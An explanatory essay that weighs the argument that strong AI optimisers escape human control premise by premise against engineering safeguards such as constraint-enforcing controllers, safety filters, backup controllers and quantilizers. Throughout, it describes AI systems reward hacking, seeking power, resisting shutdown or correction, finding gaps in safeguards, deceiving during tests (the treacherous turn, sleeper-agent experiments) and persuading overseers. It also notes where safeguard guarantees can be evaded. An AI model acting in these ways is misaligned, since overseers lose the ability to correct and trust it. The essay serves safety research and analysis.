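# Engineering replies to the claim that strong AI optimisers escape control

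## The claim that strong optimisers escape control, premise by premise

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some objective. A chess program, for example, searches sequences of moves for the ones most likely to end in a win. Some researchers have long argued that a strong enough optimiser would escape its makers' control, because its search would cover whatever the makers had left out, including the weak points of their safeguards (measures meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour). The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes Alan Turing telling a radio audience in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

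Engineers who build and run dangerous machinery often find this argument unpersuasive. Their usual reply is to limit what the machine can do, watch it, isolate it, release it in steps, and give some person or institution the power to stop it. Whether that reply works depends on which part of the argument it addresses.

Its most committed holders are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay of 2025, concludes that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would most likely cause human extinction, and gives the research leadership's probability of extinction as upward of 90% if governments take no aggressive action. In its strongest form the case rests on six premises:

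1. **Uncounted variables.** An optimiser pushes whatever its objective omits to extreme values.
2. **Imperfect measures.** The harder an optimiser works on a stand-in for the real goal, the further the two come apart.
3. **Useful means.** Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown serve most goals.
4. **Search for gaps.** A strong optimiser finds the weak point in any safeguard that stands in its way.
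5. **Misleading tests.** A system that recognises a test can behave well only during the test.
6. **No second try.** Nobody can correct the first serious failure of a strong enough system.

### Optimisers and control loops

The engineers' basic model is the control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes sensors that measure a process and send the readings to a controller. The controller compares the readings with its set points and sends commands to actuators, such as valves, breakers and motors, which act on the process. Disturbances then change the process, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle repeats. Thermostats and cruise control work this way.

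Engineers like feedback because it can work without a full model of what might disturb a system. A heating controller can correct for a draught just by measuring the room's temperature. But FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a standard textbook on feedback, also lists drawbacks. A badly designed loop can become unstable, and sensor errors directly affect the system's behaviour.

Optimisers and controllers are closely related. Control theorists minimise cost functions and AI researchers maximise rewards, and Russell puts both under what he calls the standard model, in which people fix the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Machines differ in how many ways they can find to do this. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a range of systems that all have the same set point. It begins with an ordinary thermostat, passes through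 one that also works the windows, and ends with a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

The question is what happens when a strong optimiser takes the controller's place. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the control theorist Chong, who described the AI problem as one of "controlling controllers" and thought it not so different in principle from textbook control problems. Yampolskiy himself argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

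### Premise 1: uncounted variables

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) contains the best-known statement of the first premise. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation on the website Edge in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap, printable assassination drones. Russell placed the trouble in the decisions, whereas Lanier placed it in the drone and said it makes little difference whether a group of teenagers or an algorithm sends it out.

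Suppose a factory's planning software has 100 units of budget to divide among output, pollution abatement and maintenance, and its objective counts only the amount spent on output. Any plan that spends something on abatement or maintenance, such as a 60/25/15 split, can be improved by moving that spending to output, so the best plan is 100/0/0. Abatement gets nothing because it draws on the same budget as output and adds nothing to the score, even though the objective doesn't penalise clean air.

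How bad this is depends on what the owner really values. Suppose the true value to the owner is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so that the first units in each line matter most. If the factory starts at 20/40/40, its value is 17.1. As the software moves money into output, the value first rises to 17.3 at an even split, so an owner who judged the software by its early results would be pleased with it. The value then falls to 16.7 at 60/20/20, 15.3 at 80/10/10, and 10 at 100/0/0.

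Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that a person values, and the machine's objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, and having more of any attribute uses up more of what the constraint allows. Their first theorem uses the same one-unit exchange to extend the 100/0/0 result to any number of attributes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its minimum there.

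An unmentioned attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a catastrophe. In the factory, the owner's loss stops at 10 because maintenance spending cannot go below zero. The second theorem gives two conditions under which losses have no limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, a low enough floor on the unmentioned attribute guarantees that utility ends up below that level, whatever algorithm the machine runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that trades off advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two attributes it optimises, the person eventually ends up worse off.

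The result assumes that the machine gets as close as possible to the best score, that nobody changes its objective along the way, and that only the limits of what is feasible protect the omitted attributes. If something else holds those attributes fixed, such as an enforced constraint, every gain on the machine's objective is a real gain. Letting the person revise the objective or switch the machine off at intervals also removes the guarantee of loss, although in the worst case the only safe move is to switch it off immediately. For steady improvement, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a machine that wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not hinder people from adjusting its objective. Premise 3 is that strong optimisers will fail the last of these conditions.

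Russell's word "often" leaves room for exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that extreme values are not an obvious outcome when the objective is only to reach some plausible value. If the factory software must produce 60 units and no more, then 60/20/20 and 60/40/0 score equally well and nothing pushes abatement to zero. But the pressure on the rest of the world returns if the software must hit 60 as reliably as possible, because suppressing any source of disturbance then improves the score. This is the variance minimisation that the post's title calls dangerous.

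Grace objects instead that people who worry about omitted values are imagining someone who writes down human values from memory and forgets one, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Systems that learn from large amounts of data rarely produce faces without noses. I think this is a good point about how modern systems get their objectives, but it changes the problem more than it solves it. An objective learned from data is less likely to omit a value entirely and more likely to be slightly wrong everywhere, which is the subject of premise 2.

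### Premise 2: imperfect measures

The idea that measures fail under pressure comes from economics. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart noticed statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. Strathern later put the point in the form now known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

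The standard example in AI is the reward model. People cannot grade every answer a language model produces in training, so developers train a second network to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that high predicted scores go together with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Superficial features can earn such answers a high score. The survey calls the stage at which the predicted score rises while the true value falls "reward hacking".

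The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, optimised language models against imperfect proxies, and tracked both scores. It measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. A penalty on KL divergence, a common way to restrain this kind of training, did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

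One of their findings fits the argument less neatly. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones, and the gold score peaked at about the same distance. In this experiment the damage depended on how hard the researchers optimised, not on how capable the model was. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "ground truth" was itself a model, so applying the results to real human preferences requires a further inference.

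*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a more exact result, finding that performance grows roughly as √min{log *M*, *K*}, where *M* is the number of human comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, up to constant factors, further optimisation doesn't improve performance, and more data improves it very little: going from one million comparisons to two million raises the square root by about 2.5%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion (R² of 97% to 99%). But it describes a ceiling on performance, and premise 2 requires a worse outcome than a system that stops improving.

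*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out when optimising a proxy helps and when it does harm, in terms of tails, meaning how common extreme values are. Optimisation stays useful when the true goal has heavier tails than the proxy's error. As the error's tails grow heavier by comparison, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Suppose an employer hires only the very top scorers on a test. If a few applicants are vastly better than the rest and the test's errors are modest, the top scorers will be excellent. But if the test has extreme errors because a few applicants stole the answers, the top scorers will mostly be cheats, and raising the pass mark will make the selection worse.

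*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes, as holders of the argument would expect, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless developers specify the objective with an astronomical number of bits. The paper also proves Goldilocks' law, which states that for any amount of information about the true goal, however small, some proxy does better than the present state of affairs, as long as the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. Engineers could reasonably cite this law in support of their replies, but it leaves open how anyone would know where the limit lies.

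### Premise 3: useful means

At 100/0/0, the factory software has nothing left to reallocate within the budget it was given, so its score can rise only if the budget does. It would score 150 with 150 units and nothing if it were switched off. If its available actions include borrowing money or delaying a shutdown, those actions will rank highly, even though the objective includes neither money nor survival.

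Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones: staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own abilities and acquiring resources. Russell reaches the same conclusion from the standard model, and expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend itself against interference. MIRI extends the argument to correction. If developers try to give a system a new goal, the change scores badly by the goal it already optimises, so the attempt is another obstacle to that goal.

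Alex Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a toy case, a machine can shut down, which leads to a single final outcome, or pass through a door that leads to three others. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, the best outcome lies behind the door three times out of four, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for three quarters of the possible reward functions. With 99 outcomes behind the door, the share is 99 in 100. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a broad class of decision problems with the right symmetries.

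The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems fall well short of establishing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. The toy case gives some reason to agree. It weighs all reward functions equally, whereas developers train their systems towards particular ones. It also describes optimal policies, which no trained system follows exactly. "Power" in the toy case means access to three outcomes instead of one, which is far less than control over people.

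Grace doubts the premise because the argument treats a goal-directed system as one that always takes whatever action best serves its goal. The computation this requires is intractable, so every physical agent falls short of it to some degree. She describes a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied. She also argues that short-term goals give little reason to gather resources. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating wealth to invest in better chess.

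MIRI answers that long and difficult tasks select for persistence. A system can complete a long project only if it keeps working around the obstacles that arise, and customers pay for that ability. Events have favoured MIRI on the question of demand. In 2022, Grace could describe a future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, such as image generators. By 2025, as MIRI noted, the leading companies were explicitly trying to make their models goal-oriented. This does not settle how far the persistence extends beyond the assigned task, which premise 3 depends on.

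### Premise 4: search for gaps

A system that searches for high-scoring plans treats a safeguard as part of its environment. In MIRI's example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall is. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it, and that flexibility is why it wins. Proponents of the argument say developers cannot keep a system's ability to work around obstacles to its task while removing its ability to work around safeguards, because the two are the same ability.

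As in computer security, the designers also have to close every route, because the search has to find only one. Bostrom divided the possible defences into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it, adding a shut-off mechanism or setting tripwires that halt it when something suspicious happens. Motivation selection tries to build a system that would do no harm even without such limits. Most of what engineers propose is capability control, which Yampolskiy reports is generally agreed to be at best a temporary measure against superintelligence.

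The safeguards also include people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that human reviewers cannot tell from a much more capable system's output whether the consequences will be good, because the plan depends on parts of the world that the reviewers do not understand. *The Veto Variable* suggests that the easiest way to get a high score may be to influence the people who define and enforce it, but labels this as its own inference, not a finding by Gao and colleagues.

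The claim depends heavily on the words "strong" and "any". Yampolskiy notes that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable because one can verify it line by line. He analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, arguing that a solution for that case would cover all the others. This is a sensible way to look for guarantees, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to secure a particular system this year, because the premise does not specify how strong a system must be before a given safeguard fails.

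### Premise 5: misleading tests

An engineer would normally settle such a question by testing, but Bostrom's treacherous turn argument describes a way that tests can fail. Suppose an AI system has a goal its makers would reject and is still weak enough for them to stop it. If it acts on the goal now, they will retrain it or shut it down, so it has a better chance of achieving the goal if it cooperates until it is strong. A system with a bad goal and enough understanding of its situation therefore behaves exactly like one with a good goal while it is weak, and turns on its makers only when they can no longer stop it.

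A clean test result is evidence that a system is safe rather than deceptive only to the extent that a deceptive system would have been less likely to produce it. If both kinds of system always pass, even a thousand passes do not change the odds. But a deceptive system with a one-in-five chance of revealing itself in each test has only about an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests (0.8 to the tenth power). Premise 5 therefore requires a system that deceives very consistently and can recognise tests designed to look like ordinary use.

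MIRI cites early evidence from 2024. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments at the AI company Anthropic, by MIRI's account, a model trained with secret instructions kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. The evaluation group Apollo Research reported similar findings for OpenAI's o1-preview. MIRI expects this incompetence to disappear as systems improve, and warns that clumsy early attempts lead observers to dismiss this kind of behaviour altogether. But the Anthropic researchers had put the secret instructions there themselves, so the experiment is evidence that a model can hide a purpose it already has, and much weaker evidence that training produces such purposes without researchers intending it.

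Grace treats that last question as the crux. She thinks that with enough training data, the gap between the intended goals and the goals a system learns could be very small, unless the system understands its situation and only pretends to share the intended goals. In that case, its real goals could be almost anything.

### Premise 6: no second try

Engineering usually advances through failure. After a boiler explodes, an inquiry finds the cause and the next boiler gets a better valve. MIRI accepts that modern AI also advances through repeated failure and repair, but argues that superintelligence breaks this pattern. Many of the relevant problems do not appear at lower levels of capability, so developers would have to solve them on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone, leaving nobody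 to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground as often as they like, but it has to work in space, where nobody can reach it to make repairs. The claim is compatible with any number of earlier successes. Yampolskiy likewise allows several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest. The two sides disagree about how much engineers can learn from the earlier attempts, which depends on whether experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

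### How the premises depend on one another

The six premises do different jobs, and only two of them describe a harm that could happen without the rest.

| Premise | What it needs from the others | What follows if it alone is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncounted variables | Nothing | Harm, within the system's reach, that people can correct |
| 2. Imperfect measures | Nothing | Wasted effort or harm, also correctable |
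| 3. Useful means | A flawed objective (1 or 2) to make the gathered power dangerous | Competition for resources, possibly to good ends |
| 4. Search for gaps | A reason to get past the safeguard, from 3 or from the task itself | Unreliable safeguards, with nothing yet for them to stop |
| 5. Misleading tests | A goal that differs from the makers' and is worth hiding | Test results that carry little information |
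| 6. No second try | Usually 3, 4 and 5 to explain why correction fails | High stakes, but no reason to expect a failure |

Premises 1 and 2 are already visible in ordinary products. Russell argues that recommendation algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, which does damage even if the algorithms never resist shutdown. A company that notices the problem can change the objective. If premise 3 also held, the system would come into conflict with the company, because a system that gains from keeping its objective also gains from preventing the correction. Premises 4, 5 and 6 concern, in turn, who would win that conflict, why nobody would see it coming, and why it would happen only once.

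Premise 4 can also apply without premise 3. A system with no general tendency to seek power can still break through a barrier if the barrier stands between it and a high score on its current task. Engineering replies therefore can't rule out this behaviour just by arguing that AI systems will have no ambitions of their own.

Grace's outline of the case has three steps: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and systems with bad goals will then take the future out of human hands. The gaps she identifies in the first step mainly affect premises 3 to 5, which all assume a system that pursues its goal consistently in new circumstances. Her doubts about the second step concern premises 1 and 2. She points out that people differ in their values, and that a future shaped by a machine whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than one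 shaped by some other person. So the case has to show that alignment will fall too far short, not just that it will be imperfect. For the third step, Grace lists two ways the argument could go through: rapid destruction, and a gradual transfer of power and resources to machines. The gradual version does not need premise 6, because people could survive many failures, repair each one, and still lose control over the course of decades.

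Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. In one comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed on the current state of the technology, but disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether failures are recoverable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years.

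## The control engineer's reply: bounded actuators, enforced constraints and imperfect optimisation

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how fast capability will arrive. Control engineers can offer a reply that doesn't depend on the answer, because some of their guarantees hold however clever the controller is. A valve that passes at most ten litres a second has the same limit whether a thermostat or a superintelligence controls it. Such a valve is a bounded actuator, meaning a channel of action with limits on size, speed or kind that apply whatever the controller requests. The engineers also rely on constraints that equipment enforces, and they doubt whether any system can optimise as well as the six premises require.

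### An optimiser in the refinery

The oil industry has run optimisers under hard limits since the 1970s, using a method called model predictive control (MPC). The controller uses a model of the plant to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of adjustments, and finds the sequence with the best predicted result. It makes only the first adjustment, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications up to 1999 from figures that vendors supplied. Refining made up 67% of those with a known industry. One application, in olefins production, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

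An input here is something the controller sets, such as a valve position, and an output is something it can only influence, such as a temperature. Every product in the survey let engineers put hard limits on the size of the inputs and on how fast they change. Limits on outputs were mostly soft, meaning that the controller could break them at a penalty, because a disturbance can be too large for the available inputs to counter, and then no plan keeps the temperature within bounds. Some products ranked the output limits in advance, so that the controller would give up the least important ones first. The products could therefore guarantee that inputs stayed within their limits, but could guarantee the same for outputs only while the inputs were strong enough to counter the disturbances.

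The factory software from premise 1 put all 100 units of its budget into output and none into abatement or maintenance. Suppose the owner adds a hard limit that abatement must receive at least 20 units. The best plan is now 80/20/0, and the true value to the owner (the sum of the three square roots) rises from 10 to 13.4. Abatement is safe however good the search becomes, because no permitted plan gives it less than 20. But maintenance still gets nothing, because nobody set a minimum for it. Adding a minimum of 20 for maintenance would produce 60/20/20 and a value of 16.7, close to the best possible 17.3, but the owner can add it only if someone recognises that maintenance needs one.

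Abatement also gets exactly 20 and never 21, which is normal for optimisers under constraints. Qin and Badgwell note that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet, and that a controller that uses linear programming to find its targets always places them at a corner of the permitted region. Much of the financial benefit of MPC comes from tighter control, which reduces variation and so lets operators run the plant closer to a limit without crossing it.

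The drawback is that an optimiser will fully exploit any mistake in a limit. If the rule requires spending 20 units on abatement but the factory needs 25, the software will underspend by 5 every time, whereas a careless human manager might sometimes have spent more. Premise 2 also applies to the limit. The rule counts money spent on abatement, so spending 20 units on useless filters would satisfy it.

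The refinery record is good evidence that people can run optimisers safely for decades, but these optimisers choose only among valve settings and have no option to change the limits. Engineers usually fit the optimisers' models to data from tests on the plant, and Qin and Badgwell warn that such models generally can't predict behaviour far outside the tested range. They add that even thorough simulation usually can't cover every scenario. When an important sensor fails, two of the leading products switch themselves off. A refinery can tolerate that because simpler control loops run underneath the optimiser.

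### Safety filters

MPC puts the limits inside the optimisation, whereas a safety filter puts them in a separate component between the controller and the actuators, so it can be used with any controller. The usual mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s.

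The engineer first chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative where it isn't. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero.) Far from the boundary, *h* is large and the system may approach quickly. At the boundary, *h* is zero and the system may not approach at all.

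A robot is 8 metres along a straight track, with a wall at 10 metres, and its controller sets its speed directly. The distance to the wall, *h*, is 2 metres. Driving towards the wall at speed *u* reduces *h* at the rate *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. With α = 1 per second, the permitted speed is 2 metres per second, so the filter reduces a command of 5 to 2 but passes a command of 1 unchanged. The limit falls to 1 at the 9-metre mark and to 0.1 at 9.9 metres. If the controller always commands full speed, the gap shrinks from 2 metres to 0.74 after one second and to 0.10 after three, but the robot never reaches the wall.

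The main theorem is that any controller that picks its commands from the permitted set keeps the system in the safe set, provided that the commands don't jump abruptly as the state changes. This holds whatever the controller's aims or intelligence. A cautious controller, a random one and a hostile one are all limited to 2 metres per second. Ames and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same method to keep a small wheeled robot in its lane and at a safe distance behind another. In that experiment, *h* was the distance to the robot ahead minus the distance covered in the minimum following time.

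Real sensors and brakes are imperfect, but the theorem tolerates some error. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the permitted commands drive it back. A steady sensor bias is worse. If the robot's sensor reads half a metre short, the filter lets the robot continue towards a true position of 10.5 metres, and it hits the wall on the way. Engineers can add a half-metre margin once they know about the bias, but they can't choose a margin in advance for a controller that has found a way to change the sensor's readings.

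Weak brakes reduce the number of states that a filter can keep safe. Suppose the robot is moving at 5 metres per second and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 2.5 metres to stop, so if it is 2 metres from the wall, it will crash. Ames and colleagues deal with this by choosing an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defining *h* as the smallest clearance that the manoeuvre would leave. Here *h* is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the negative value marks the state as unsafe. With this definition, the filter has to intervene earlier.

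### A simple controller in reserve

Complicated controllers often perform best but are the hardest to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way to use one without trusting it. In his Simplex architecture, the complicated controller normally runs the plant, with a much simpler, thoroughly checked controller as a backup. Engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still bring the plant back to safety with the available actuators. A monitor switches to the backup before the plant leaves this region.

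For the robot on the track, the simple controller could apply full braking, and the recovery region is every state with positive clearance. Sha's example, in a 2001 article, was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its backup used control laws from the older 747.

Simplex greatly reduces what engineers have to prove. They don't have to explain the complicated controller, because the guarantee depends on the simple controller, the monitor and the switch. This makes the approach attractive for large neural networks, which nobody can verify line by line. However, it requires a simple controller that can cope alone. One exists for an aircraft, but it is less clear what the equivalent of full braking would be for a system that negotiates contracts or writes software, since stopping halfway can be worse than either finishing or never starting.

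### Sampling instead of maximising

Filters and backups protect only what engineers have described, and maintenance would still get nothing. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method that also protects variables nobody has listed. Her example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, is a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

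Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the plans that human traders make. It ranks these actions by its objective and samples at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the traders, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that picks the best plan in the distribution.

Sampling from the top fraction *q* of plans makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including measures nobody has written down. If one trader's plan in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000. A maximiser has no such bound and would choose the crash every time if it made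 the most money. In the factory, if one past budget in a thousand starved maintenance, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose such a budget at most once in a hundred, even if nobody had mentioned maintenance.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, while hard selection might choose only among bad ones. The paper also asks where trusted distributions come from, which is the main difficulty. Human plans make a fairly safe baseline for tasks humans already do, but they contain few solutions to problems humans can't solve, and solving those problems is a large part of the reason for building strong systems.

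The bound also covers only one draw. If a system quantilizes ten steps in a row with *q* = 0.1 each time, the whole sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so steps that are each ordinary can add up to a very strange plan. Sampling whole plans avoids this, but requires a distribution over whole plans that the designers trust.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation than doing the task properly. But it expects weaker optimisation to reduce performance significantly, because this would limit all of a system's planning and not just the harmful part, so it doubts that the benefits would justify the loss. It also describes a more targeted limit, training a system only on outcomes within a short horizon. It cites an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in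 which this limit, combined with approval feedback, avoided multi-step reward hacking by language-model agents.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it studies, so premise 3 is not limited to perfect maximisers. In the toy case from premise 3, even a random choice among the four outcomes avoids shutdown three times out of four. But if the base distribution accepts shutdown 99% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 avoids shutdown at most 10% of the time, almost entirely because of that baseline.

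### What the guarantees assume

None of these four methods puts a condition on how intelligent the controller is. They do have conditions on other parts of the system.

| Method | Guarantee | Model | Sensors | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with hard input limits | Commands stay within the limits | None for the commands; accurate predictions for their results | Good enough to correct the predictions | The optimiser cannot edit its own limits |
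| Safety filter | The system stays in the safe set | How each command changes *h* | Good enough to calculate *h* | Every command that affects *h* passes through the filter, and some safe command always exists |
| Simplex | The plant stays recoverable | How the plant behaves under the simple controller | Fast enough to detect the edge of the recovery region | The switch always works, and the complicated controller cannot block it |
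| Quantilizer | Expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline | A base distribution with low expected harm | None for the bound itself | The system really samples, and carries out the plan it drew |

The authority column matters most for the argument about strong optimisers. A proof about the robot on its track covers every command the controller can send to the wheels, but not a message that persuades a technician to raise the speed limit, because the model contains no technician. Holders of premise 4 can therefore accept all of these theorems. They would say that a strong optimiser will look for something the theorems' assumptions left out. The engineer replies that the theorems still help, because they turn an unlimited worry about what a clever machine might do into a short list of parts to protect.

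### The overseer has limits too

People who oversee a machine act through bounded actuators of their own. They may have a limited number of staff, a relay that takes time to open, or a legal power that reaches only so far. Suppose a process drifts away from its proper state, and drifts faster the further it has gone. The simplest model of this is

dx/dt = ax + u,

where *x* is the deviation, *a* is its growth rate, and *u* is the overseer's correction, which cannot exceed *U* in either direction. The process pushes outwards at the rate *ax*, and the overseer can push back at most at the rate *U*. Recovery is possible only while |*x*| is below *U*/*a*. Beyond that, the deviation keeps growing even with the overseer at full effort.

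With *a* = 1 per hour and *U* = 10, the limit is 10. If the overseer takes *T* hours to notice the problem, decide what to do and act, the deviation grows by a factor of e^(aT) in the meantime, so it has to start below (*U*/*a*)e^(−aT). A delay of two hours lowers the limit from 10 to 1.35. A deviation of 1.2 then grows to 8.9 before the correction begins and shrinks afterwards, while one of 1.5 grows to 11.1 and keeps growing despite the correction. Either doubling the overseer's strength or acting 42 minutes sooner would raise the limit to 2.7.

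This makes premise 6 precise without assuming a hostile intelligence. Correction fails after a certain point, and when the process is fast and oversight is slow, that point comes early, while the deviation still looks small. If *a* is negative in the same equation, there is no such point, because deviations die out on their own and a delay does little harm. Engineers therefore prefer processes that settle down when the controller is off.

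In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published in 2003, the control engineer Gunter Stein warned his colleagues about processes that do not settle down on their own. He said that unstable systems are measurably harder to control than stable ones, that their controllers are operationally critical, and that even with a controller they are stable only locally, meaning near their normal state. The second point applies directly to AI. If an aircraft would tumble without its flight computer, a crew that distrusts the computer cannot just disconnect it. Similarly, an organisation that lets an AI system run an unstable process needs something like Sha's second controller, because an off switch is not enough.

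### Can anything optimise that well?

The other half of the engineers' reply concerns the optimiser itself, which the premises describe as finding the best available action, or something close to it, over long periods. In *At least it's an ethos?*, notes for a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, Ben Recht (2026) argues that this is impossible for problems of any reasonable complexity.

An exact solution requires working backwards from the end through every situation that could arise, and their number grows very quickly as the horizon lengthens. With ten choices at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. Engineers therefore use approximations, and Recht points out that they can then never be sure they are solving the original problem. The problem is harder still when a system must infer the state of the world from imperfect measurements. It is then at best PSPACE-complete,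 which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient general method, and at worst undecidable, which means that no general method exists. Recht concludes that a supposed superintelligent optimiser "isn't actually solving optimization problems".

His second point is that optimal solutions can be fragile. The best-behaved problem in the field is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which steers a linear system while minimising a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort. If the controller can measure the full state, the result tolerates sizeable errors in the model. In practice, measurements are noisy, so engineers add an optimal estimator and call the combination LQG. In a 1978 paper, John Doyle showed that such a controller has no guaranteed safety margins. In his example, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the system unstable, although the controller is optimal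 for the model it was given. Recht had said in his preceding lecture that simple feedback controllers work for rather poorly specified systems, while optimal control needs well-specified ones.

This weakens parts of the argument for loss of control, including the theorems behind premises 1 and 3, which assume a machine that optimises as well as possible. Fragility also turns premise 6 against the argument, because a long plan to overpower people would have to work in conditions the machine has never tried, against opponents it has modelled imperfectly. Recht says real robustness comes from years of simulation and pilot programmes, and those would be hard for a machine with a secret plan to arrange.

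But an agent can win without finding the best plan, as long as it outdoes its opponents. Nobody has solved chess, yet Stockfish beats every human player with approximate search. Intractability also affects the defenders, who have to find the gaps in their safeguards before the machine does. And a fragile optimiser may still be unsafe, since a controller that goes unstable can wreck the plant without furthering any goal. Recht's advice is close to premise 1. He writes that a goal of simply minimising cost yields "cheap, fragile garbage", and that designers have to write everything they care about into the cost function, the constraints or the method of solution. His argument is stronger against the idea of a flawless planner than against a system that is merely better than people at the tasks in question.

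Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, is more hopeful about the same mathematics and proposes making formal optimal control theory central to AI alignment. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware to society, each with its own measurements and controls. In his toy model, a network's internal weights are the state, and the updates during training are the control. The output is a single score, such as toxicity, which he treats as a weighted sum of the network's weights plus noise. Standard LQR methods then calculate updates that hold the score near its target.

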